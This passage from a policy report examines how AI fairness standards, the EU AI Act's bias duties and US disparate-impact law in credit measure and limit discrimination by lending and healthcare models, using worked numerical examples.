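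The standard combines the results into a single rating, using formulas from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. The tester first calculates a Bias Index for each protected characteristic from n measures:

Bias Index = √[ sum of (measured value − ideal value)² / n ]

The ideal value is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score then combines the indexes for m characteristics:

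Fairness Score = 1 − √[ sum of (Bias Index)² / m ]

A perfect score is 1, and the paper treats 0.9 or more as fair. One of its examples uses German data that classify people as good or bad credit risks. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the original data, then trained another after resampling the data so that equal shares of women and men were good risks. In this table, differences are the men's rate minus the women's, and the ratio is the women's share divided by the men's:

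| | Ideal | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: difference in share of good risks | 0 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Training data: ratio of those shares | 1 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Model: difference in true positive rates | 0 | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| Model: difference in false positive rates | 0 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Model: average of those two differences | 0 | 0.101 | 0.039 |
| Bias Index | 0 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
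| Fairness Score | 1 | 0.896 | 0.914 |

With the original data, the squared deviations from the ideal values sum to about 0.054. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.104. Because sex is the only characteristic tested, the Fairness Score is 1 − 0.104, or 0.896, just short of 0.9.

Balancing the data raised the score to 0.914, which counts as fair, yet both gaps in the model's predictions grew. Among good risks, the model had recognised men more often by 6.8 percentage points, and it now recognised women more often by 8.9. Among bad risks, it had passed men more often by 13.3 points, and this gap grew to 16.7. The score rose partly because balancing automatically makes the two training-data measures perfect, and partly because the two prediction gaps now favour opposite sexes and so largely cancel when averaged. If the score had included only the three measures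 of the model's predictions, it would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888.

The procedure also requires the tester to check each measure against the paper's 10% tolerance. The gap of 16.7 points fails this check, but the paper does not specify whether one failure blocks a certificate.

Averaging across characteristics can also hide a problem. A lender with a Bias Index of 0.17 for race and zero for sex and age would get a Fairness Score of 0.902. A customer who saw only that score would not notice the result for race, which is visible in the separate indexes.

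Some accurate systems could never pass on these five measures. If 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay their loans, and the training data reflect this, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would score only 0.79. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that people can manipulate the choice of groups to get a favourable result.

The Indian government has funded software to automate the standard. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) demonstrates the software on the COMPAS data about reoffending, comparing a model trained to be fair with one that uses race without any fairness constraint. It reports a gap in selection rates of 18.7 points for the "fair" model and 10.6 points for the other. But its version of the Bias Index measures each model's distance from the "fair" model instead of from the ideal values, so the "fair" model automatically gets a perfect score of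 zero and the other gets about 0.20. Measured against the ideal values, the "fair" model would score about 0.38 and the other about 0.18, which reverses the ranking. Either the published figures contain an error, or the formula gives the less fair model the better score.

An advantage of standards that specify a test is that outsiders can find such problems, because the method is explicit. The Indian score may also come into wider use. Agarwal and Nene report that a study group at the International Telecommunication Union has included it in draft guidance on testing voice chatbots.

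IEEE 3198-2025, published in May 2025 and known in draft as P3198, takes a similar approach (IEEE, 2025). It classifies the causes of unfairness, defines measures and specifies how to calculate them. Its test cases specify the test setup in detail, so two testers should be able to get the same result for the same system. IEEE's summary doesn't mention a pass mark. Another IEEE project, P3591, would add a method for analysing the causes of disparities in credit and other decisions.

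### What each document fixes

In this table, "no" means that the document leaves the choice to the organisation.

| Document | Groups | Measure | Test data | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | No | No, but describes several | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | No, but requires a list of groups at risk | No, but requires a written reason | Partly: representative and separate from training data | No, but requires one in advance |
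| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | No |
| IEEE 7003 | No, but requires a list of stakeholders | No | Partly: criteria for choosing validation data | No |
| NIST's framework | No | No | No | No |
| India's TEC standard | No | Partly: fixes how to combine measures | Partly: tests in several scenarios | No, though the paper behind the score suggests 0.9 |
| IEEE 3198 | None in IEEE's summary | Yes, defines several | Partly: conditions in test cases | None in IEEE's summary |

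CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* outlines a draft European standard that would add requirements for assessing bias under the AI Act.

### The argument over process standards

Defenders of process standards argue that any single measure or limit would be wrong for some users, because a standard such as TS 12791 applies to organisations of every size and to systems as different as credit scoring and cancer screening. The Indian technology industry body nasscom (2023) raised this objection during consultation on India's draft standard. It welcomed uniform measures but warned that fairness differs between sectors and that the draft might not suit all of them.

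BSA, a group representing large software companies, went further in *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment* (2023). It called the scoring and testing too prescriptive and wanted TEC to explain how to choose a measure instead. It also opposed third-party audits, partly because AI auditors had no professional body to train or govern them. Its members had an interest in the outcome because they might have had to pay for such audits. But the German credit example supports BSA's concern about scoring, since a model with larger gaps in its predictions got a better score.

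Standards for specific uses could name the measure, even though general standards need flexibility. A standards body could publish a short supplement to TS 12791 for unsecured personal loans that named the groups to compare and required lenders to report each group's approval rate among people who can afford the repayments. Another supplement, for skin-cancer tools, could require reporting of the share of cancers missed at each skin tone. nasscom suggested something similar when it asked TEC to work with financial regulators and test the draft in each field. Britain's BS 30440 is already specific to healthcare.

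Critics of process standards object that a certified organisation can still run a biased system. A lender could follow TS 12791 carefully, set a tolerance of 20 percentage points, justify it in writing and keep refusing creditworthy applicants in one group far more often than in another. If it also held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, customers might reasonably but wrongly think this proved its loans were fair. Some certificates cover individuals rather than organisations or systems. Agarwal and Nene point out that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, offers this kind of certification in AI quality.

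A management certificate is not offered as proof of fairness, but that doesn't help a customer who was misled into thinking it was. Process requirements still make bias easier to find and correct. Many practitioners interviewed by researchers did little or no testing for bias, so a standard that made them choose a measure of bias and set a limit on it would be an improvement. Written records also give regulators something to check, as in the Earnest case.

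This reply depends on someone outside the organisation seeing the records. TS 12791 requires organisations to share differences in accuracy with "relevant stakeholders", which may not include the public or the people the system refuses. Anyone who advertises a certificate should therefore publish the groups they compared, the gaps they found and the limit they set. An organisation that follows TS 12791 already has this information, so publishing it would take little extra work. A hospital or bank that buys a tool can require the same information in the contract without waiting for the standards to change.

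## The EU AI Act and the draft European standard on bias

The EU's AI Act will require some of the work that voluntary standards only describe. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to look for bias, act on what it finds and keep evidence of both. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, partly because the European standards meant to explain them were late. The standard on bias was still a draft in November 2026.

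### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and three matter most here: deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (European Commission, 2026) covers all three. Public services include healthcare, but only if the system is used by a public authority or on its behalf. The civil-liberties group Statewatch reproduces the list, which also covers software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances.

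The Act's list of high-risk systems does not include car and home insurance, although a pricing model can disadvantage a group there too. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud or calculate how much capital a bank must hold. If a fraud model wrongly blocks more loan applications from one ethnic group than from others, discrimination law still applies, but the Act's bias duties for high-risk systems do not.

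In healthcare, small differences in use can determine whether a system is high-risk. In the European Commission's example, an AI system that a public authority uses to send out mammogram invitations is high-risk if it also checks who is eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside this entry, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities. A public health service that ranked patients by predicted spending to fill a limited number of places, as some US health systems do, would be setting priorities, so its tool would probably be high-risk. A private hospital that used the same tool for its own patients might fall outside this entry.

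Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 6(1), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. It would normally cover the skin-cancer tool DERM if Skin Analytics sold it in the EU.

A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Credit-scoring systems rarely qualify for this exception because it does not cover systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can request that documentation.

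### What the four main articles require

Article 9 of the Act, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It must therefore choose its measure before seeing the results, but it can decide which measure to use. The lender in the earlier loan example could measure the gap among all applicants or the much smaller gap among those who could afford the loan, and Article 9 gives it no reason to prefer either.

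The most explicit duties on bias are in Article 10, which covers the data for training, validating and testing a system. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the places where the deployer will use the system and the groups it will be used on. The provider also has to address its assumptions about what the data measure. The US care-management tool went wrong by using medical spending to find sick patients, and a developer covered by Article 10 would have to consider that choice.

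All of this concerns data. A provider could use well-balanced data and still build a model that works badly for one group, perhaps because it chose a cut-off that suits the majority. The provider would have to treat that problem mainly as a risk to fundamental rights under Article 9, which is much less specific about bias.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to report performance for particular groups only where appropriate. Article 15 deals with bias directly only for systems that keep learning after launch. Suppose a credit model refuses most applicants from a small town. It then gets little data on whether people there repay, and goes on refusing them. The provider must reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

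Article 27 separately requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. Recital 96 mentions healthcare as one of these public services. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A bank could complete it by describing the risk to older applicants, without calculating approval rates by age.

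Article 27 also covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A hospital does not need to do this assessment for a diagnostic tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The provider's tests and the hospital's paperwork could therefore both miss bias in how the hospital's staff use the tool.

A testable fairness requirement has six parts, and these articles settle some of them better than others:

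| Part | What the Act settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The system's intended purpose | Whether to test the model's output or the final decision |
| Groups | Groups on whom the deployer will use the system, and those that discrimination law protects | Which groups to compare, and whether to combine characteristics |
| Quantity measured | A metric that the provider defines in advance | Which metric |
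| Test data | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | How many people from each group |
| Tolerated disparity | A threshold that the provider defines in advance | How large it may be |
| Consequence of failing | No sale if the remaining risk is unacceptable | When a disparity makes the risk unacceptable |

The Act has much stronger consequences than the voluntary principles, because authorities can fine a provider or take its product off the market. But two insurers with identical systems could set different thresholds for acceptable bias, so one could sell its system while the other would have to redesign it.

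### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare outcomes by ethnicity, a provider needs data whose use EU data protection law restricts. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

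The permission covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can test for bias on those characteristics under the ordinary data protection rules. An organisation may use special-category data only when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and record why it needed them.

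Some of these safeguards will make testing harder. A bank that buys a credit model may know its applicants' ethnicity, while the provider knows how the model works. Read literally, the ban on sharing stops the bank from sending the data to the provider or to an outside auditor. The provider could instead send its testing software to the bank, which would run it and return only the totals for each group. The deletion requirement means that a bank that tests every year may have to collect the same information again, which depends on applicants' willingness to answer. Estimating ethnicity from names might not avoid the restrictions, since the estimate may itself count as sensitive data.

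Article 4a does not create a duty to test. Its permission "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias for deployers or for providers of systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty under Article 10, but only once that article applies. The permission takes effect earlier so that they can prepare.

Suppose a bank buys a credit score and lets staff override it. The provider will have to examine its data for bias and test the score. The bank will have to describe the risks to applicants, and Article 4a lets it compare its final decisions by ethnicity if it meets the conditions. But none of these four articles expressly requires that comparison, though overrides could introduce a disparity that the provider never sees. A lender that builds its own model is also the provider and has both sets of duties.

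### When the duties begin

The amendment, also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect in late July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties mainly because standards and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

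Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a lender starts using a credit model in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once it significantly changes the model's design. Whether retraining the model on new data counts as such a change is uncertain. For medical devices, the exemption covers a whole product line. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before August 2028 can keep selling more units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their designs have not changed.

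This exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it also rewards providers that launch just before the deadline. A device launched in July 2028 may be no safer for patients than one launched in September, but only the provider of the September device will have to show that it looked for bias.

The duties for medical devices could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including Article 10. The Parliament and Council list bias among the AI-specific risks that the Act addresses in addition to product law. The Commission would therefore have to identify equivalent protection against bias in medical device law before dropping the Act's duty on bias, and a general requirement that devices be safe would probably not qualify.

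### How a standard turns legal wording into checks

Harmonised standards are meant to explain what providers must do in practice to meet requirements such as "appropriate measures" in Article 10. The Commission requests a standard for particular parts of the law, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts it. These are two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The national bodies collect comments during a public enquiry and normally vote on the final text. Providers gain a legal advantage from following the standard only once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

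The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, shows how this works for Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the draft's table of contents, which includes clauses on criteria for acceptable risk, a test plan, test reports and an evaluation of the remaining risk. An inspector who cannot easily judge whether a threshold was "prior defined" can check whether the provider set its criteria before the test and whether the report uses the same ones. For example, if the plan limits the difference in error rates to three percentage points and the report gives a difference of four, the provider has not met its own criterion.

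The draft also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, which Article 9 does not. According to the German engineering association VDE, safer design comes first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. If a diagnostic tool missed more cancers on dark skin, its provider would first try to improve the model, then add a safeguard such as review by a dermatologist, and rely on a warning in the instructions only for whatever risk was left.

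A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. If an authority doubts that a credit model's bias tests were adequate, the provider can show that it followed the relevant clauses, and the authority then needs a reason to think that this was not enough. Without a standard, the provider would have to justify every choice itself. The presumption does not protect a lender from an applicant who sues for discrimination.

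The wording of the standards matters especially in finance, because providers of credit and insurance systems will assess their own compliance. Biometric systems are currently the only systems listed in Annex III that may need an outside assessor, so no independent body will check a credit model's bias tests before launch unless another law requires it. A medical device that needs outside assessment goes to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to examine products.

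### The state of the three standards

| Standard | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, in public enquiry until the end of July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft of November |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists EN 18286 as published, but publication alone does not give the presumption of conformity. The standard covers a provider's compliance procedures, so it can assign responsibility for bias tests without defining a good result.

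The risk standard comes closest to addressing how much bias is tolerable. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, by design, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An informative annex, which contains guidance rather than requirements, discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

The draft standard is based on product safety, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This approach needs care when the harm falls mainly on a minority. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people apply for loans, 50 of them from a minority, and a model wrongly refuses 10% of the majority and 16% of the minority. Eight minority applicants are wrongly refused, compared with five if the rates were equal. The disparity adds only three refusals per 1,000 applicants, which a provider might call negligible, but it makes a minority applicant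 60% more likely to be wrongly refused than a majority applicant. A provider could set an objective limit on either figure, so if a standard doesn't specify which one to use, the provider's choice could determine whether the model passes.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, could settle such matters. The Commission requested it to support the Act's requirements on data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the draft as defining concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices in the algorithm. This scope is wider than the wording of Article 10 and would include the model with balanced data and a badly chosen cut-off.

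The scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they have specified for the system. This wording is practical because someone has to decide which differences are intentional, but the people a system refuses do not write its specification. A lender might accept a model that rejects reliable borrowers from a small group because finding them costs more than their loans would earn. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, so the lender could not exempt unlawful discrimination by declaring it wanted. The harder cases are disparities that are not clearly unlawful and that neither the provider nor the deployer objects to.

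CEN and CENELEC had hoped to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026, but the bias standard was still in draft in November and is very unlikely to meet that target. Its drafters have about a year to address comments, publish the text and have it cited before the duties for credit and insurance begin on 2 December 2027. If they are late, the duties will still apply from that date, and providers will have to interpret "appropriate measures" themselves.

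### Who should decide how much disparity is tolerable

The lending example shows why Davis and Schmidt object to leaving value judgements to technical bodies. Engineers can calculate that members of the minority face a 60% higher chance of wrongful refusal, but whether the minority should have to accept that risk is a question about rights, and those who decide it for the whole EU should be accountable to voters or courts. Committee members are not elected, and people who have been refused loans seldom have the time or money to attend technical meetings. Yet once the Official Journal cites the committee's text, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it has met the requirements it covers.

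Efforts to speed up the work have strengthened this objection. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organisations asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, after the first is published. If a group finds a serious flaw in the rules on bias, providers could still use the flawed text for some time before the committee corrects it.

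CEN and CENELEC reply that their committee has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small businesses, academics and campaign groups. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which remains open to all stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) proposed more guidance on mitigating bias when the committee circulated a working draft of prEN 18283 in March 2026. The committee also sent the risk standard to the Commission before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

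Participation helps most with problems participants can see. A trade union is likely to notice a weak rule on recruitment software but may have little to contribute on error rates in cancer screening. Being invited to comment also does not give participants the power to change the text.

prEN 18228 does not set a tolerable level of discrimination, but this makes the problem worse because each provider then sets its own. A company that sells credit scores is less accountable to the public than a standards committee and has a financial interest in setting a high limit. Courts can still decide discrimination claims, but only after the harm has occurred and if someone sues. An applicant who sees only her own refusal may not know that the model treats her group worse.

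Different bodies could do the technical and political parts of the work. A committee of engineers and statisticians is well placed to specify how to calculate a difference in error rates, how to report its margin of uncertainty and when a group is too small for a reliable result. A public authority could then set the disparity at which a provider has to justify its system or stop selling it, with different figures for loans and cancer screening. The Act already allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are public rules with a similar legal effect to standards, when suitable standards are missing. Common specifications would probably take longer to agree, and the Commission might also prefer not to set a number. But if it did, people who disagreed with the number would know whom to hold responsible.

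Equality bodies, the public agencies that help enforce discrimination law, could provide some of the missing scrutiny even without a common limit. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider if necessary. They can challenge a provider's threshold only if the documentation includes the disparities the provider found, so the bias standard should require providers to record disparities for each group.

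## Credit and insurance: when a disparity counts as discrimination

The EU's AI Act leaves providers to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. US credit law has traditionally used a test called disparate impact, which sets no numerical limit. The lender must justify the difference, and its lending rule can still fail the test if another rule would have served the lender about as well with less harm. The federal rule on credit has rejected this test since 21 July 2026, but it still applies to home loans and under some state laws, and some insurance regulators have adopted versions of it.

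### The three steps, applied to a credit model

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe a disparate-impact case as three steps, in which the burden of proof moves between the two sides:

1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice leads to worse outcomes for a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice has a business justification.
3. The person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

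Suppose a lender's model for personal loans approves 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants. The model doesn't use race as an input, but it does use whether the applicant owns a home. According to Rouzer, the gap in home ownership between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022.

At the first step, a refused applicant points to the approval rates. The rate for Black applicants is 80% of the rate for White applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points in groups of this size, so this one is very unlikely to be an accident. It is less clear how large a gap must be to count. Many lenders ask whether a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, and Gillis and colleagues report that some commentators draw the line at a ratio of 0.90. In their simulation with German credit data, the same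 model would trigger the test at a limit of ten percentage points but not at 15.

At the second step, the lender replies that homeowners default less often and that including homeownership makes its predictions more accurate. Most lenders with a reasonably accurate model should be able to make a similar argument.

At the third step, the applicant's expert builds a model that uses rent and bill payment history instead of home ownership. It approves 540 Black applicants and 594 White applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.91. It is 84.6% accurate, compared with 85% for the original, so it makes eight more wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants. The case now depends on whether those eight extra mistakes disqualify the alternative.

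The legal wording doesn't settle this. Gillis and colleagues found that official descriptions of a valid alternative range from "equally effective" to "approximately equally effective" to serving the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. The lender in the example would probably win under the first description and could easily lose under the last. For housing, the federal housing department explicitly rejected "equally effective" in its 2013 rule and again in 2023. It required only that the alternative be supported by evidence and not be speculative.

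### How lenders search for another model

Few applicants can build a rival credit model, so most searches for alternatives happen inside the lender. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this works for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending unit. The unit first sorts models by risk, then checks each input for an obvious link to race or sex. It runs a full disparate-impact test on the models that decide approvals and prices.

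If the test finds a disparity, most lenders use a method called drop-one. They remove one input, retrain the model, record the change in accuracy and disparity, then put the input back and repeat with the next. This takes little computation and is easy to explain to an examiner, but it tests few of the possible alternatives. For a model with 100 inputs, it tries 100 alternatives but none of the 4,950 that remove two inputs, and it never tries new inputs or a different kind of model. It can also fail if other inputs carry the same information. If the lender in the example dropped home ownership but kept the applicant's postcode and length of residence, the disparity might hardly change.

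A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Gillis and colleagues ran a smaller version of this search on three public datasets, including mortgage applications from Boston. They varied the inputs, settings and type of model, and used software designed to reduce disparities. This produced 250 to 464 usable models per dataset. Some of the most accurate models came from the software for reducing disparities, so searching for a fairer model can also turn up a more accurate one. However, the mortgage models predicted whether a lender had approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid, so their accuracy measures only how well they matched past decisions.

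Many lenders keep race data, and even the test results, away from the people who build their models, because using race to build a model could count as disparate treatment. This makes the search harder. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can use it, since someone who ran it 150 times could work out a good deal about applicants' race.

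Some lenders hardly search for less discriminatory alternatives. One interviewee's institution compares the default rates that a model predicts for Black and White borrowers with their past default rates, and treats the model as low risk if the predicted gap between the groups is no wider than the past gap. This check addresses the second step of the legal test but not the third. It shows that the disparity has a basis in past repayment, but not that the lender needs a disparity of that size.

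### How much accuracy a lender may have to give up

Gillis and colleagues list three rules of thumb that lenders use to decide whether an alternative model performs well enough: its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, it is within the margin of uncertainty around the current model's performance, or it is better than that of the lender's previous model. The alternative in the example meets the first, since it is only 0.4 points less accurate.

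Whether it passes the second depends on how many applicants are in the test. With 2,000 applicants, the margin of error on an accuracy of 85% is about 1.6 points, so the alternative passes easily. With 200,000 applicants, the margin shrinks to about 0.16 points and the same alternative fails. A large lender would therefore have less room to reduce disparities than a small one, for reasons unrelated to fairness. A fixed tolerance avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it.

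This disagreement arose over the model that Upstart, a US company, uses to assess loan applicants for banks. In 2020 Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than White applicants, and it found an alternative model with a smaller disparity. It proposed accepting alternatives whose accuracy fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's accuracy. Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy, and the monitor's final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse. The search for an alternative went better than most would, because Upstart had volunteered for the review and the monitor had access to the model, but the two sides still couldn't agree on how much accuracy to give up.

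Many lenders would give up almost no predictive power to reduce a disparity, according to interviews by Black and colleagues. One vendor described modellers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50. Another had heard the argument that a change in the sixth decimal place was meaningful. Yet some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a lender that accepts that decline could not accept a smaller one to reduce a racial disparity.

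Lenders have a better argument than this suggests. On a million applications, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions, and some of those are loans that people can't repay. A sensible comparison would count the harm to these borrowers and to the creditworthy applicants whom the current model refuses, as well as the lender's losses. Overall accuracy weights all these mistakes equally, so a lender that reports only accuracy leaves out much of what a court or regulator would need to know.

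### The limits of the search

Equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that firms should have to make reasonable efforts to find it. A firm is better placed to search than an applicant, since it has the data and can change the model before anyone is harmed.

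In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) agree that less discriminatory alternatives usually exist but show that this is hard to prove. They calculate which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, given each group's size and base rate. The made-up lender from earlier sections makes 260 wrong decisions and has a 30-point gap in approval rates. A rule with the same number of mistakes could in theory cut the gap to four points. But to build it, the lender would have to know exactly who would repay and then deliberately get 260 cases wrong, all in the direction that narrows the gap. No real lender has that knowledge, so such an alternative is weak evidence of what the lender could have done.

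The second limit arises in court, where the applicant's expert may have both the data on which the lender built its model and the later applications. Laufer and colleagues point out that the expert could write a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for lending. Ordinary machine learning can produce a subtler version of this problem, a model that has in effect memorised its data. The usual safeguard is to test a model on data that its builder has never seen, but in a lawsuit there may be no such data left.

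Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that no purely numerical definition of an alternative can work. A court would have to judge whether the proposed model is reasonable and would perform well on future applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the lender's own. The expert's model in the loan example would do well on this test, because it swaps one input for another and a judge can see why it might work.

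The same problem affects lenders that test thousands of models and keep the fairest, since some models will look fair on the test sample by luck. A lender can guard against this by setting aside some applications, choosing a model without using them, and then measuring that model's disparity on them once.

Third, finding the best alternative can take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that searching for a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The result concerns the worst cases, and Laufer and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to be an obstacle in practice, though lenders might cite it as an excuse for not searching. A lender can look for a better model without having to find the best one. When Laufer and colleagues generated alternative models at random and tested them on new data,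 some had smaller disparities, in certain cases with no loss of performance.

For simple models, a more systematic search is possible. Laufer and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gillis and others that limits both kinds of error and uses mathematical optimisation to look for the linear model with the smallest disparity. According to *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024), such a search can also refute the claim that an alternative exists. That would help an honest lender, but only for the kind of model and dataset searched, and the lender could still have collected better data.

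### The federal credit rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through a rule called Regulation B. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B set out the three-step test. Under that test, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a less disparate effect.

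In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency deleted that sentence and added a statement that the law does not provide for an effects test. Its legal argument runs as follows:

1. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.
2. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact in laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.
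3. ECOA has no such phrase. It also has no exemption that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination.
4. The old rule relied entirely on reports by congressional committees, which cannot supply what the text lacks.
5. ECOA therefore covers only disparate treatment.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. The strongest objection is to the second premise. Another section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans, also doesn't mention consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that this section appears alongside others that point to disparate impact, while nothing in ECOA does. It also concedes that the court explained this part of its decision only briefly, so either reading is possible.

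Opponents also noted that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that intentional violations can involve different degrees of intent. And when Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, senators wrote in a report that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Lower courts have mostly accepted or assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact, though the CFPB says they barely examined the statute's text.

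The CFPB also argued on practical grounds that fear of liability may push lenders to take race into account and to avoid policies that would expand credit. It added that the test may burden AI developers and so discourage models that could reach more borrowers. Opponents objected that the proposal gave no example of lenders using race in this way. The interviews by Black and colleagues support part of each side's case. Lenders use estimates of race to compare finished models, but many work hard to keep race out of the models themselves. A model chosen through such a comparison applies the same criteria to every applicant, unlike a lower cut-off for one group.

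The new rule still forbids lenders from using a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. The lender in the example would comply if it included home ownership because home ownership predicts repayment, but would break the law if it did so to keep Black applicants out. The approval rates could be identical either way, so evidence of a violation would have to come mainly from emails, minutes and witnesses. Commenters said intent is especially hard to prove when a model has learned its own criteria from data.

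The change may affect testing more than lawsuits. Black and colleagues found that lenders tested mainly because federal examiners expected them to. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another pointed out that testing without a legal duty can create risk, presumably because it leaves a record of disparities. But one commenter told the CFPB that banks would keep their programmes because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. The interviews took place before the final rule, so they can't show whether lenders will keep testing. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to test their models, but it declined to add this to the rule.

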